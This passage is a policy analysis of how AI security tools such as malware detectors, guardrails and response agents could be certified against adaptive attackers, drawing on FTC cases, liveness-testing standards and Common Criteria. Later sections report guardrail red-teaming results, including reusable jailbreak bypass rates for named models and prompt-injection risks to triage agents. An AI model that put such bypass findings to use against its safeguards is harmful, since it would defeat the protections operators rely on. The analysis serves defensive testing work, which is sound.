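Two NIST project pages, *Cyber SI Profile* and *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, show that the profile and the controls are still unfinished. The 2027 date comes from NIST's January outline and is subject to available resources. Mondaq reports that NIST has also asked the public how to measure the security of AI agents, so NIST evidently doesn't think it has the answer yet.

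Private companies do not have to follow any of these documents. Federal agencies must apply NIST's general catalogue of controls to most of their systems, so the AI version may eventually matter more to them. KPMG (2026) suggests that regulators could use the cybersecurity profile as a benchmark for diligence. If they did, a company that had ignored the profile might have to explain why after a breach. Following it could help a company show that it had been careful, but would not show that its detector worked.

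### The White House tests measure attackers

In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced AI models. What press reports describe as "cybersecurity tests" measure how well a model can hack, not how well defences work (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The executive order behind the framework asks companies to give the government previews of powerful models before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

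Suppose a model breaks into 30 of 50 test networks. This shows that the model could be dangerous in a criminal's hands, but it provides very little evidence of how well any security product works, because the networks may have had no detector, or the detector may have raised an alarm that nobody acted on. To test a defence, a laboratory would have to run the same attacks with and without it, let the attacker adapt, and count how much harmless activity the defence blocked.

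The hacking tests could still help indirectly, by showing laboratories which AI models would make good adaptive attackers. But when the framework was finished, a White House official gave no details of the metrics or of how the government would report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The White House still hadn't published the framework in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Keeping individual test tasks secret is sensible, but outsiders can't use the results if the metrics are secret too.

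### Evolv and the duty to support a claim

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can demand evidence even without a standard test. American law bans deceptive business practices, and under the FTC's long-standing policy a company needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before advertising it. How much evidence is reasonable depends on the claim, the harm if it is false, the cost of testing it and what experts in the field would expect. If an advertisement says tests prove something, the company must have those tests.

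In November 2024 the FTC used this law against Evolv, which sells walk-through scanners that use AI to look for weapons. More than 800 American schools had them. The FTC alleged that Evolv made false or unsupported claims that the scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless items, and that they were more accurate, faster and cheaper to run than metal detectors. In October 2022 a scanner missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used to stab another student. When the school raised the scanner's sensitivity, the false-alarm rate reached 50%.

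Evolv's handling of test results had already attracted criticism. In 2022 the BBC reported that an independent testing centre had found the scanner missed large knives in 42% of 24 walk-throughs, and that the public version of the report left this out. The sample is small, but one missed knife is enough to disprove a claim to detect all weapons.

Evolv settled, and the order bans it from misrepresenting its products' detection rates, false alarms, speed, labour costs or test results, or how they use AI. Evolv also had to let certain schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. The order doesn't set a minimum detection rate or prescribe a test. Evolv said the case concerned its past marketing and not whether its system was useful. The order is compatible with that, because a scanner that misses some knives may still be worth buying if the buyer knows how many it misses.

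Even an honest buyer can find it hard to measure a scanner's detection rate. In 2024, New York's police tried Evolv's scanners in the subway. In 2,749 scans, they found 12 knives and no guns, and had 118 false alarms. About 9% of the alarms were therefore real, but the police couldn't calculate a detection rate because they didn't search everyone who didn't set off an alarm.

A second FTC case, also from late 2024, concerned a claim about robustness. IntelliVision said that nobody could trick its facial recognition software with a photo or video. The FTC alleged that the company lacked adequate evidence for this. The FTC's order requires IntelliVision to have competent and reliable testing, using methods that experts generally accept as accurate, before it makes such claims. The company must also document the methods and results, including any information that contradicts them.

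That last condition works reasonably well for face recognition, because laboratories have a published standard for testing whether fakes can fool a biometric system. If the FTC imposed the same condition on the maker of an intrusion detector, the two sides would probably have to argue over which methods experts accept. The maker might produce a test that used a fixed list of attacks, and the FTC's expert might reply that a valid test needs an adaptive attacker. The FTC could still win easily if the maker had no test at all or had misreported one.

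Britain's advertising code similarly requires marketers to hold documentary evidence for objective claims. In both countries the rule applies only to claims a company chooses to make. A company needs much less evidence to advertise "next-generation AI protection" than to say its product "blocks 99% of unknown attacks". Strict enforcement could therefore encourage vague advertising, unless buyers insist on figures.

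### Testing for the American military

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, requires realistic tests of whether an autonomous weapon will work as intended against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. The directive excludes autonomous cyber capabilities, so this requirement doesn't apply to cyber defences.

Under other military rules, testers do attack the defences. Operational tests of major systems can include an adversarial assessment, in which a red team imitates a realistic enemy and attacks a unit while it uses the system for its normal work. This shows whether the software raises an alarm and whether the soldiers notice the attack and recover. A December 2024 manual specifically covers operational testing of AI-enabled systems. But an off-the-shelf malware detector is unlikely to get an operational test of its own, and test results may be classified.

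Supervised testing also needs enough supervisors. In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, cut the staff of the Pentagon's operational testing office roughly in half. The department's AI strategy of January 2026 listed testing among the obstacles to rapid deployment and set up a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. Slow approval can leave soldiers with an outdated detector, but a waiver gives the buyer no evidence about how the new one would handle an attack.

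Purchasing rules mostly cover contractors' own security. Under the CMMC programme, which the Pentagon is phasing into contracts, companies that handle sensitive military information generally have to meet 110 requirements. They must have protection against malicious code and keep it up to date, but don't have to measure how many attacks it stops. The defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to write security requirements for contractors' AI and, separately, to develop a common framework for assessing the AI models it uses. That framework could include a robustness test, but Congress didn't specify one.

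### Model risk in banks

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and another American bank supervisor issued guidance on model risk, which is the danger of losing money by relying on a model that is wrong or misused. They asked banks to have each important model checked by people who could challenge its developers, to monitor it in use, and to compare its predictions with what happened. They applied the guidance to models that banks buy as well, and said vendors should provide test results.

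In April 2026 the supervisors replaced this with shorter guidance, aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It keeps the main principles but leaves out generative AI and AI agents, which the supervisors consider too new and fast-changing. A bank could reasonably apply the guidance to an intrusion detector that uses older machine learning, but it would not cover a triage agent built on a language model, the kind of tool banks have the least experience with. Banks' general duties to manage risk still apply to such agents.

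Comparing predictions with outcomes works better for fraud than for intrusions. If a fraud model approves a stolen card, the customer will usually complain, so the bank learns about the mistake. Missed intrusions rarely show up in the bank's records, so a validator would also have to stage attacks.

The model risk principles of Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, in force since May 2024, require independent validation and explicitly address AI. They apply to banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. Under a Bank of England scheme called CBEST, accredited testers have imitated real attackers against important financial firms' live systems since 2014. Like the tests that European law requires of some banks, each CBEST test examines one firm's whole defence, and the findings stay confidential.

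### Britain's code and the ETSI standard

The British government published its voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025. Its 13 principles cover a system's life from design to end of use. The code applies to AI systems generally, including machine-learning firewalls, whereas the EU AI Act's high-risk rules do not cover most such products.

Under Principle 9, developers must test every system they release as part of a security assessment, and operators must test it again before they deploy it, with the developers' help. The code also tells developers to treat a major update like a new model and repeat the security tests. It recommends independent testers with relevant skills, and says that developers should share the test findings with operators. This would especially help operators under NIS2, who have to judge their tools without any general right to the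 vendor's figures.

The code requires developers to test before release ("shall") but only recommends that they use independent testers ("should"). A vendor could therefore meet the requirements by having its own staff run a list of old attacks. The code doesn't specify what the attacker knows, how many tries the attacker gets, or how many attacks may succeed.

ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification in 2025 and then into a European standard, EN 304 223, in early 2026. The standard keeps the 13 principles but divides them into more detailed provisions, making it easier for an assessor to check whether a company has met each one. Like the code, it has no pass mark for robustness. It isn't one of the standards the Commission requested for the AI Act, so following it creates no presumption of conformity with Article 15.

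This flexibility is defensible because the document covers everything from chatbots to factory sensors, and a fixed number of tries that suits one would be pointless for another. The code and the standard are useful as a minimum, because a buyer can put them in a contract and ask to see the test report. The buyer still has to know enough to judge whether the test was adequate.

### What each approach can catch

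American and British authorities rely on prescribed processes, claims backed by evidence, and supervised testing, which catch different failures. One hypothetical case is a vendor that sells an intrusion detector to several hundred companies.

| What goes wrong | Prescribed process (NIST, the British code) | Substantiated claims (FTC) | Supervised testing (CBEST, the Pentagon) |
|---|---|---|---|
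| The vendor never tested the detector against attacks | Catches it, if someone checks the records | Catches it only if the vendor claimed otherwise | May reveal weaknesses where a customer undergoes a test |
| The vendor advertises a figure its tests don't support | Usually misses it | Catches it, often after customers have bought the product | Customers may notice, but can't easily tell others |
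| The vendor tested honestly but with weak attacks | Usually misses it | Hard to prove | Can catch it, if the red team attacks the detector |
| An update makes the detector easier to evade | Catches it if the vendor repeats a good test | Misses it until someone shows that an old claim is now false | Misses it until the next test |

A prescribed process is the easiest to check, and it applies before anyone gets hurt. An assessor can read a threat model and confirm that a test took place without knowing how to attack a neural network. The main weakness is that such an assessor may be unable to tell a demanding test from an easy one.

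The duty to support claims requires the vendor, which knows the product best, to gather and pay for the evidence. It also covers new technology without new legislation. But the FTC can investigate only a few companies, and it often learns of a problem from a visible failure, such as one that leaves a student with a knife wound. It is much more likely to overlook a tool's failure to detect an intrusion.

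Supervised testing is the most realistic approach, but it is expensive and depends on the testers' skill. If a bank's red team gets in with a stolen password, the test exposes an important weakness in password security but may not show whether the bank's detector works.

The lack of an accepted protocol matters most when a vendor has tested honestly but with weak attacks. When Nasr and colleagues tested agents using GPT-5 Mini, their fixed attack never succeeded but their search attack often did. A vendor that had run only the fixed attack could have followed a reasonable process and reported its result truthfully. An authority that considered the test too easy would have to persuade the vendor or a court that a competent tester should have tried harder, without an agreed number of tries or level of skill to cite.

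## Where has certification against attackers worked, and what made it possible?

Certification against attackers has worked best for face-recognition liveness checks and for the chips in bank cards and passports. In both fields, vendors, laboratories and large buyers rely on the same tests, and the testers try hard to defeat the product. Certification was possible mainly because attackers had few ways to attack these products and because powerful buyers insisted on a certificate.

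A liveness check tests whether a camera is filming a living person or a fake, such as a photo, a mask or a video on a screen. Banks use these checks when someone opens an account on a phone. Most rely on machine learning and reject suspected fakes without human review, so they are automated defences, like malware detectors.

### How a laboratory tests for fake faces

The main standard, ISO/IEC 30107-3, first appeared in 2017. The current edition, ISO's *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), covers presentation attacks, in which someone shows a fake to the camera or another sensor. It classifies fakes by how they are made, so masks that share a material and method belong to one class even if they copy different faces.

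Laboratories report the share of real people the software wrongly rejects and, for each class of fake, the share it accepts as real. An example in the standard shows why the classes must be reported separately. System 1 stops every fake in nine classes and none in the tenth, so it stops 90% overall. System 2 stops 85% of the fakes in every class. System 1 has the better average, but an attacker who discovers the tenth class can get in every time.

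The standard doesn't say how many fakes may get through. Laboratories and certification programmes decide that. iBeta, an American laboratory that NIST accredits for these tests, uses three levels, which it describes in iBeta's *ISO 30107-3 Presentation Attack Detection Confirmation Letters*:

| Level | Time per class of fake | Tester's experience | Cost limit for a fake | Fakes that may get through | Real people it may reject |
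|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 hours | None | $30 | 0% | 15% |
| 2 | 2 to 4 days | At least one earlier test of this kind | $300 | 1% | 15% |
| 3 | 7 days | At least ten earlier tests, plus 16 hours of research | Looser | 5% | 10% |

The share of fakes a product may accept rises with the level because the attacker is stronger, so 5% at Level 3 is probably harder to achieve than 0% at Level 1. At Level 1, iBeta aims to present 150 fakes from each of six classes, mixed with attempts by real people, and the product must reject all 900 fakes. Even a product that stops all 150 fakes of one class could let through about 2% of similar ones.

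The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops standards for logging in, runs a certification programme and accredits laboratories to test products. Its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) allows a biometric component, such as a phone's face unlock, to accept at most 15% of the fakes in any class, or 7% at the higher level. Software that compares a selfie with an identity document may accept at most 7% in any class and 4% overall. Laboratories use fourteen classes of fake and fifteen test subjects. The vendor picks the operating threshold but can't change it during the test. The product may also reject real people at most 5% or 7% of the time, depending on the level. To prevent a product from passing through a lucky result in a small sample, the upper end of the confidence interval for this rejection rate must fall below the limit.

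An acceptance rate of 7% is quite high if the attacker can keep trying. If each try were independent, someone with a fake of that quality would have about a 30% chance of getting in within five tries. A buyer therefore also needs to know how many failed tries the product allows before it locks people out.

FIDO and iBeta chose pass marks that vendors could meet with some effort, rather than deriving them from a theory of how much security is enough, and changed them as they learned more. An early FIDO draft required less than 20% in most classes and less than 50% in all of them. FIDO moved to 7% in 2020, then added the easier 15% level in 2021. iBeta originally had no limit on rejecting real people, then set one at 20% and later cut it to 15%. This is a reasonable way to start, and it shows that people can use an acceptance criterion before it is perfect.

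### How far the agreement goes

The agreement mostly covers what to measure, and pass marks still differ widely. A product could pass FIDO's lower level while accepting one in seven fakes of a given class, but one successful fake in 900 attempts would fail it at iBeta's Level 1. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because FIDO counts a success only if the software also matches the fake to the person being impersonated. Even so, a buyer can learn very little from a claim that a product "passed liveness testing" without knowing which test and level it passed.

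ISO warns that two laboratories won't necessarily get the same error rates, because results depend on the testers' skill and the fakes they choose. It also says that tens of thousands of classes of fake fingerprint are easy to define, and that results for today's materials don't carry over to new ones. So even this field lacks a protocol that gives "comparable results" in the strict sense. Buyers still use the tests because a product that has survived several days of competent attacks is more likely to resist future ones than a product nobody has attacked.

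iBeta is careful about what a pass means. It calls the result conformance with the standard and not certification, a change it made after a NIST audit in 2019. Each letter names the exact version of the product, and some vendors have separate letters for their Android and iPhone apps. But iBeta publishes letters only with the vendor's consent. Vendors can also retry after failing, twice while getting ready for the test and once during it, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta’s biometric presentation attack detection testing levels up*, an article that iBeta sponsored. A letter therefore shows that a version passed, but not how many earlier versions failed.

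### Paying for an attacker who adapts

At the easier levels, testers can adapt their fakes to the product to some extent. If a product asks the user to smile or blink, iBeta makes fakes that can do so. At Level 3, testers adapt much more, studying one product and adjusting both the masks and the lighting to suit it.

iBeta once thought this was a bad idea. In Biometric Update's *Biometric PAD testing benefits from government certification and level playing field*, Gail Audette of iBeta explained that testers would have to know a vendor's application as well as its own developer did, and that the cost to the client would be prohibitive. iBeta launched Level 3 in June 2025 after clients asked for it. By July 2026 it had published Level 3 letters for products from three companies, Yoti, Incode and Shufti Pro.

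This is an encouraging precedent for AI security tools. The cost of adaptive attacks is one of the main obstacles to testing such tools, and here some vendors decided that the result was worth paying for. iBeta also standardized the attacker's effort without prescribing the attack, by limiting the number of days and setting a minimum level of experience. However, BixeLab, another laboratory, complains in Biometric Update's *Level 3 biometric PAD tests are spiking* that people compare Level 3 results without considering the test conditions.

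### Attackers who go around the camera

ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers only attacks at the sensor. It doesn't cover injection attacks, in which someone bypasses the camera and feeds false video directly into the software. A product could therefore stop all 900 of iBeta's fakes and have no protection against injection attacks.

Injection attacks are also much easier to repeat than presentation attacks. A criminal with a mask has to hold it up to a camera for every attempt, whereas a working injection can run at volume, as experts at the European Association for Biometrics point out in Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*. Chris Allgrove, technology chief of the testing company Ingenium, describes protection against presentation attacks as fairly mature and injection as the industry's main fear in 2026. Attackers may have turned to injection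 because liveness checks improved, or because it is cheaper.

Separate standards had to follow, and in December 2026 they are still incomplete:

- **CEN/TS 18099.** This European specification covers the testing of defences against injection. CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024) gives it provisional status and an initial life of three years, after which it could become a full European standard.
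- **ISO/IEC 25456.** The international version was still a working draft in mid-2026, according to ISO's *Biometric data injection attack detection*. iBeta expects publication in 2027. Allgrove's estimate, in Biometric Update's *Fraud, evolved*, was early 2028.
- **FIDO.** Allgrove says that FIDO has added injection requirements to its certification of biometric components.

More than seven years passed between the first standard for presentation attacks and the European standard for injection attacks. In that time, a vendor could have excellent test results for attacks that criminals were starting to abandon. To cover both kinds of attack, a vendor now needs several assessments. Liang (2026) reports in *ShareID secures high-level certification across PAD and IAD standards* that the French company ShareID obtained certification covering three separate documents.

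The European specification's tests can get harder without anyone rewriting the standard, which may help it last. In Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), also sponsored by the laboratory, David Yambay of iBeta explains that testers give each attack a weight based on factors such as the time and expertise it takes. A test at a given level includes every attack up to a certain weight. If new software makes a difficult attack easy, that attack's weight falls and lower-level tests include it too.

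### How Common Criteria grades attackers

This way of weighing attacks has long been used in Common Criteria, the international scheme on which the EU's EUCC certificates are based. The vendor writes a security target, which describes the product, its configuration and the threats it should resist. An accredited laboratory then checks those claims. Many security targets follow a protection profile, a shared set of requirements for one type of product, such as a smartcard. Profiles make certificates easier to compare, because otherwise one firewall vendor could claim resistance to a dozen threats and another to only two.

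The evaluators also look for weaknesses and try to exploit them. They score each attack on the time it takes, the expertise, inside knowledge and equipment it requires, and how hard it is to get access to the product. If an expert (6 points) could exploit a flaw within two weeks (2 points), using only public information, ordinary equipment and unlimited access, the total would be 8. Any attack that scores below 10 is within reach of the weakest attacker the scheme considers, so the product would fail at every grade. If the attack also required closely held design information (7 points), the total would be 15, and the product could still pass at the middle grade but not at the two highest.

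The points depend partly on judgement, but they give laboratories a common scale for measuring an attacker's effort. Guardrail testers have no scale that is as widely accepted.

Common Criteria has worked best for smartcards. European chip makers, card issuers, laboratories and certification bodies meet to agree on which attacks evaluators should try and how to score them. They add new attacks as researchers discover them. Governments and banks then require certified chips for passports and payment cards. Even so, evaluators can miss serious flaws. In 2017 researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic and elsewhere found that certified chips from Infineon had been generating weak encryption keys for years. Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on about 760,000 identity cards.

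Evaluations are also slow and expensive. In 2006 the US Government Accountability Office found that a mid-level evaluation could cost several hundred thousand dollars and take one to two years. The American scheme has since moved to profiles that specify the tests in detail, and it aims to finish each evaluation within six months. The detailed tests make results more comparable, but evaluators search less for unknown weaknesses. About thirty countries recognise one another's certificates, but generally only if the search for weaknesses was at a low grade or the tests came from a jointly written profile. Countries are evidently less willing to rely on each other's judgement when the result depends heavily on the evaluators' skill.

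### A certificate as a snapshot

Mariia Bakhtina, who studies certification at Masaryk University, says in an interview that buyers commonly take "certified" to mean a product has no vulnerabilities (Zorz, 2026, *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it*). The certificate means only that a laboratory checked one version of the product, in one configuration, against claims the vendor wrote.

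Her team's 2024 analysis matched publicly known vulnerabilities to certified products. Leaving out smartcards, about six in ten of these vulnerabilities became public after the product's certification date. Outsiders may have years to study a product after certification and only months before it, so this doesn't mean the evaluators did a poor job. But a buyer who reads only the certificate will miss most of the known problems. The buyer also can't learn from the certificate whether it is still valid, or how the product compares with its rivals.

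A certificate for an AI security tool would go out of date even faster. If a maker retrained its malware detector every month, it would produce about six models during a six-month evaluation, and the certificate would cover only the first.

Some protection profiles cover products that use machine learning. One for biometric device unlocking can include tests with fake faces and fingerprints, and ISO/IEC 19989-3 adapts the Common Criteria method to presentation attacks. Intrusion detection is tested much less rigorously. The American requirements for intrusion prevention systems have evaluators check that the product correctly applies the administrator's rules, but set no minimum detection rate for disguised attacks. A guardrail vendor could apply for a certificate without using a profile, but its security target might cover only who can change the guardrail's settings.

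### Surveillance cameras and airport scanners

A new standard for intelligent video surveillance shows that a field can agree on how to grade software without testing whether attackers can deceive it. IEC's *Video surveillance systems for use in security applications* (2026) sets out tests for software that detects events such as intrusion, loitering or an abandoned bag. It grades performance under conditions of varying difficulty, including night, heavy cloud, camera shake and an obscured view.

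These tests are useful because an alarm should work in the dark. But they measure robustness to changing conditions, so a high grade would be weak evidence that the alarm would detect a burglar who finds out which movements the software ignores.

Airport scanner software looks for explosives and, increasingly, other prohibited items that passengers may have tried to hide. American and European authorities have laboratories test the equipment before airports can use it, but keep the detection requirements and test details secret because publishing them would show terrorists what the scanners miss.

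Secret tests work fairly well for airport equipment because very few organisations need to understand the results. The authority sets the requirement and approves the equipment, and an airport only has to buy from the approved list. A company choosing a malware detector has no such authority to rely on, so it would have to trust a secret test without knowing whether the attacks in it resembled the ones it faces.

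Authorities can also restrict equipment they have already approved, as a certification system should allow when confidence in a product falls. The European Union had let the newest checkpoint scanners screen liquids in containers larger than 100 ml, but in September 2024 it brought back the limit, citing a technical issue. In July 2025 it approved one manufacturer's updated software for screening larger containers again.

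Approved equipment is also only part of a checkpoint. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover American investigators had got banned items past airport screening in 67 of 70 tests. The tests covered staff and procedures as well as machines, so the scanners may still have met their specifications. A product certificate is therefore weak evidence that the whole defence works.

### What made these schemes possible

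Four conditions helped, and AI security tools meet them to very different degrees.

| Condition | Liveness checks | Malware detectors | Guardrails | Response agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers have few ways in | Mostly, until injection spread | Partly | Partly | No |
| Laboratories can group attacks and estimate their cost | Roughly | Partly | Poorly | Poorly |
| A buyer or authority can demand the certificate | Yes | Possible | Possible | Possible |
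| The product stays the same long enough | Usually, for a named version | Often not | Sometimes | Rarely |

#### Few ways in

An attacker who shows a fake face to a phone has to fool one camera. A malware detector that scans files also has a fairly well-defined input, although the attacker can rewrite nearly everything inside the file. Endpoint products are harder to test because an intruder may log in with a stolen password instead of using a malicious file.

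Guardrails meet this condition better than one might expect, because everything they judge has to pass through them. A laboratory can list and test each type of input, such as the user's messages, images and retrieved documents. It would need to check that the list is complete, or it will repeat the mistake of testing the camera while attackers use another route.

An agent that triages alerts or responds to incidents reads logs, emails, file names and web pages, and an attacker may have written parts of any of them. The attacker might mislead the agent about one alert, flood it with other alerts, or trick it into isolating a healthy server. A laboratory could test only one kind of attack, such as malicious text in emails, but the certificate would then have to state that limit prominently.

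#### Attacks that laboratories can group and price

Laboratories can't list every possible fake, as ISO's remark about tens of thousands of classes shows, but they can pick a few classes that represent a certain level of effort. A limit of $30 or $300 makes sense for masks because every mask takes materials and work.

By contrast, an attack on software may take an expert weeks to find but almost no effort to copy, as the single change that beat Cylance's malware detector showed. A laboratory that measured only the effort of finding an attack would underestimate the danger of one that thousands of criminals can reuse. Laboratories could instead score the difficulty of discovery and reuse separately. For malware detectors, they could also group attacks by the kinds of change they make to a program. Such tests would miss some attacks, as fingerprint tests do.

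Guardrails are harder to certify, because an attacker can express the same request in endless ways and the types of attack overlap. The number of tries and the time to first success measure an attacker's effort better than a list of attack types does. Response agents pose the same problems, and testers may also disagree about whether an agent made a mistake. Unlike a mask shown to a face scanner, which is always a fake, a suspicious server may be worth isolating even if the alarm later proves false.

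#### A buyer who can insist

Governments and large customers can do the most to create this condition. Singal (2026) reports in *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS* that companies providing officially recognised electronic signatures and similar services in the EU have until the end of 2026 to meet biometric testing rules, which cover presentation attacks, injection and face matching. Yambay says that such a deadline is forcing many vendors to take injection testing seriously. In the United States, NIST's identity guidelines for federal agencies also require injection detection, according to Biometric Update's *iProov certified for biometric deepfake protection with Ingenium IAD test*.

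This kind of demand also attracts laboratories. Mayhew (2026), in *Accredited testing lab options grow as IAD providers seek edge*, finds that more laboratories are becoming qualified to do standards-based biometric testing. Banks, governments or insurers could create similar demand for tests of malware detectors, guardrails and agents, but only once good enough tests exist.

#### A product that holds still

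Liveness software changes too, and ISO warns that even slight changes to hardware or software can make earlier measurements useless. Naming the exact version in each letter is an honest way to handle this, and it works if the vendor releases major versions only a few times a year. Allgrove argues that injection tests need repeating regularly even if the product hasn't changed, because the attacks improve.

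A vendor of malware detectors could keep a tested model in service for longer, but the model would then miss more new malware. Updating the model is probably better, even though the certificate would then describe an older version, provided someone quickly repeats the most important attacks against the updated model. A guardrail that runs separately from the language model it protects can stay fixed for months, but it would still need a new test if the language model changed.

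Response agents change the most after testing. Suppose a laboratory tests an agent that can read alerts and isolate laptops. A month later, the customer lets it disable user accounts too, and the vendor replaces the underlying language model. The product still has the same name, but the agent can now do more damage, and nobody has tested whether the new model is easier to deceive.

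## What would a certification scheme for AI security tools need?

A certification scheme for AI security tools would need to certify a narrow claim, report how hard testers tried to disprove it, and withdraw the certificate when the claim stops being true. Liveness testing and Common Criteria are good models for much of this. The harder problems are that a skilled attacker keeps searching until something works and that many of these products change every week.

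### What the certificate should claim

No laboratory can test whether a product "stops AI-powered attacks", because the phrase leaves out who the attacker is and how hard they try. A testable claim includes the threat model. For a tool that isolates infected machines, the claim might have two parts:

- When an attacker takes over a Windows laptop by a known method, the tool isolates it before the attacker reaches a second machine in at least 95% of cases.
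- Ten skilled testers, who could all practise on the tool, each needed more than 20 hours to find a reliable way around it.

The claim also has to state what it leaves out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for something similar in audits of the companies that build the most advanced AI models. Every audit report would list and explain its exclusions, including any that arose because the company refused access. Under that rule, the certificate for a text-only guardrail would have to say that nobody tested it on images.

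### How much a perfect score proves

Suppose a product misses a share p of attacks, and a laboratory tries n independent attacks. The chance that the product stops all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The laboratory wants this chance to be at most 5%, so that a product this weak would rarely get a perfect score by luck:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

Since ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, n has to be about 3/p. So if no attack succeeds in n trials, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 3/n.

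| To show that the miss rate is below | Trials needed, with no misses |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

If a product misses one attack, the test needs 473 trials instead of 299 to support the claim that it misses less than 1% of attacks. Retries also weaken the claim. A product that really misses 1% of attacks has about a 5% chance of passing the 299-trial test, but about a 14% chance of passing at least once if the vendor can take the test three times with fresh attacks. A certificate should therefore state how many times the product failed the test.

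The trials also have to be independent, and attacks on software often aren't. NSS Labs' *Cyber Assessment Firm Identifies Evasion Vulnerabilities in Enterprise Firewall Products* describes a test of seven firewalls that used 5,752 evasion techniques in 53 categories. If a firewall stopped every technique and the techniques were independent, its miss rate would probably be below 0.05%. But if techniques in the same category tend to succeed or fail together, the test is closer to 53 trials, and the miss rate could be as high as about 5.5%.

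### Why the calculation fails against someone who searches

The formula assumes that attacks are drawn at random from a fixed collection. An adaptive attacker instead looks for one method that reliably gets past the product, then uses it everywhere. Even if a product misses only one attack in 1,000, an attacker who makes 1,000 random tries has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works. If that method is reusable, the product's miss rate against that attacker is then close to 100%.

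Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) show in *AI Security Leaderboard* how much the search method matters. Working for the research organisation FAR.AI, they tested whether the safeguards on leading AI models would block requests for help with hacking and with several types of weapon. They counted a bypass as reusable if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one of these areas. They drew 1,000 attacks at random from more than 100 million combinations of known techniques, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

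| Model, July 2026 | Reusable bypasses among 1,000 random attacks | Reusable bypasses among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Lower bound only |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Lower bound only |

The expert raised the attack success rate on Gemini from 1.8% to 46% with the same set of techniques, so neither figure is the definitive miss rate.

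The zero attack success rates are good results, but they don't rule out successful attacks. By the 3/n rule, up to about 0.3% of the random attacks might still work on Claude Fable 5. That is roughly 300,000 of the 100 million combinations, and an attacker needs only one. Timm and colleagues also didn't test attacks that adapt to the model's responses, though they plan to add them later.

### Reporting how long the search took

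A certificate can report how much effort testers spent before they first succeeded. Suppose ten testers work separately on each of two hypothetical products for up to 80 hours. Eight of the ten find a reusable bypass in each product, so both have an attack success rate of 80%. But the times are very different:

- Product A: 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 12, 15 and 20 hours
- Product B: 35, 41, 48, 52, 60, 66, 71 and 78 hours

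After 20 hours, eight testers have beaten Product A and nobody has beaten Product B. A buyer whose security team would notice a week of failed attacks should prefer Product B.

*Helpful to a Fault* (2026) applies survival analysis, a method medical researchers use to study how long patients live, to this kind of data. The survival curve gives the probability that nobody has found a bypass after a certain number of attempts. Subtracting that probability from 1 gives the curve for the probability that someone has found one, and the paper uses the area under this second curve to summarize the results in one number. In the example, the area is the average number of the 80 hours during which a tester has a working bypass. It is about 56 hours for Product A and 19 for Product B.

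If all ten testers fail, the laboratory can certify that ten people each spent 80 hours without success. The formula for perfect scores applies here too if each tester's whole search counts as one trial. With ten trials, the chance that a similar tester would succeed in 80 hours could still be as high as 26%. To show that this chance is below 1%, the laboratory would need 299 testers. AI agents could carry out that many searches much more cheaply, but copies of one agent probably share blind spots, so 299 runs would be weaker evidence than 299 independent testers.

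Laboratories should record attackers' hours themselves. When Anthropic invited outsiders to attack an early version of its guardrail, it had to estimate their total effort from usage logs and a survey of 69 participants. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) puts the total between 3,241 and 7,417 hours and warns that participants may have overstated their time. Cost is a useful second measure, but it depends on the attacker's tools. The $58 figure for Grok assumes the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. Costs will also fall as AI gets cheaper, so a certificate should say when they were measured.

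### Levels of effort, and two kinds of test

Buyers face different attackers, so a scheme needs several levels. These are illustrative:

| Level | Attacker | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reuses known attacks | A fixed set of attacks, the same for every product |
| 2 | Can also buy the product and practise on it | The fixed set, plus ten testers working separately for 80 hours each |
| 3 | Also knows how the product works inside | All of the above, plus three experts with the code and the model for 40 days |

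The fixed set lets buyers compare products, and the testers look for weaknesses specific to one product. Timm and colleagues' results suggest that a cheap fixed test can also show testers where to look. For the two weaker models, random attacks and the expert did best in nearly the same areas. This is encouraging, but it rests on only two models, and the expert used the same techniques as the random attacks. A tester who invents new techniques might find different weaknesses.

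The ten testers at Level 2 would cost $120,000 per product, assuming a rate of $150 an hour. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that the simplest of their audits would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and the next level $1 million or more. Those audits cover much more than one product, including a company's safety decisions, so testing a single tool should be cheaper.

### Limits on false positives and wrong actions

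A product could reach any of these levels by isolating every machine, so the scheme has to limit false positives in the same test, at the same settings. Under the 3/n rule, a laboratory needs about 300,000 harmless events without a false alarm to show a false-positive rate below one in 100,000. The firewall test had 6,481 harmless samples, so even with no false alarms it could only show a rate below about one in 2,200. Laboratories could get enough events by running the tool in monitoring mode at several companies. One company's traffic wouldn't be enough, since the same harmless program may cause thousands of identical events there.

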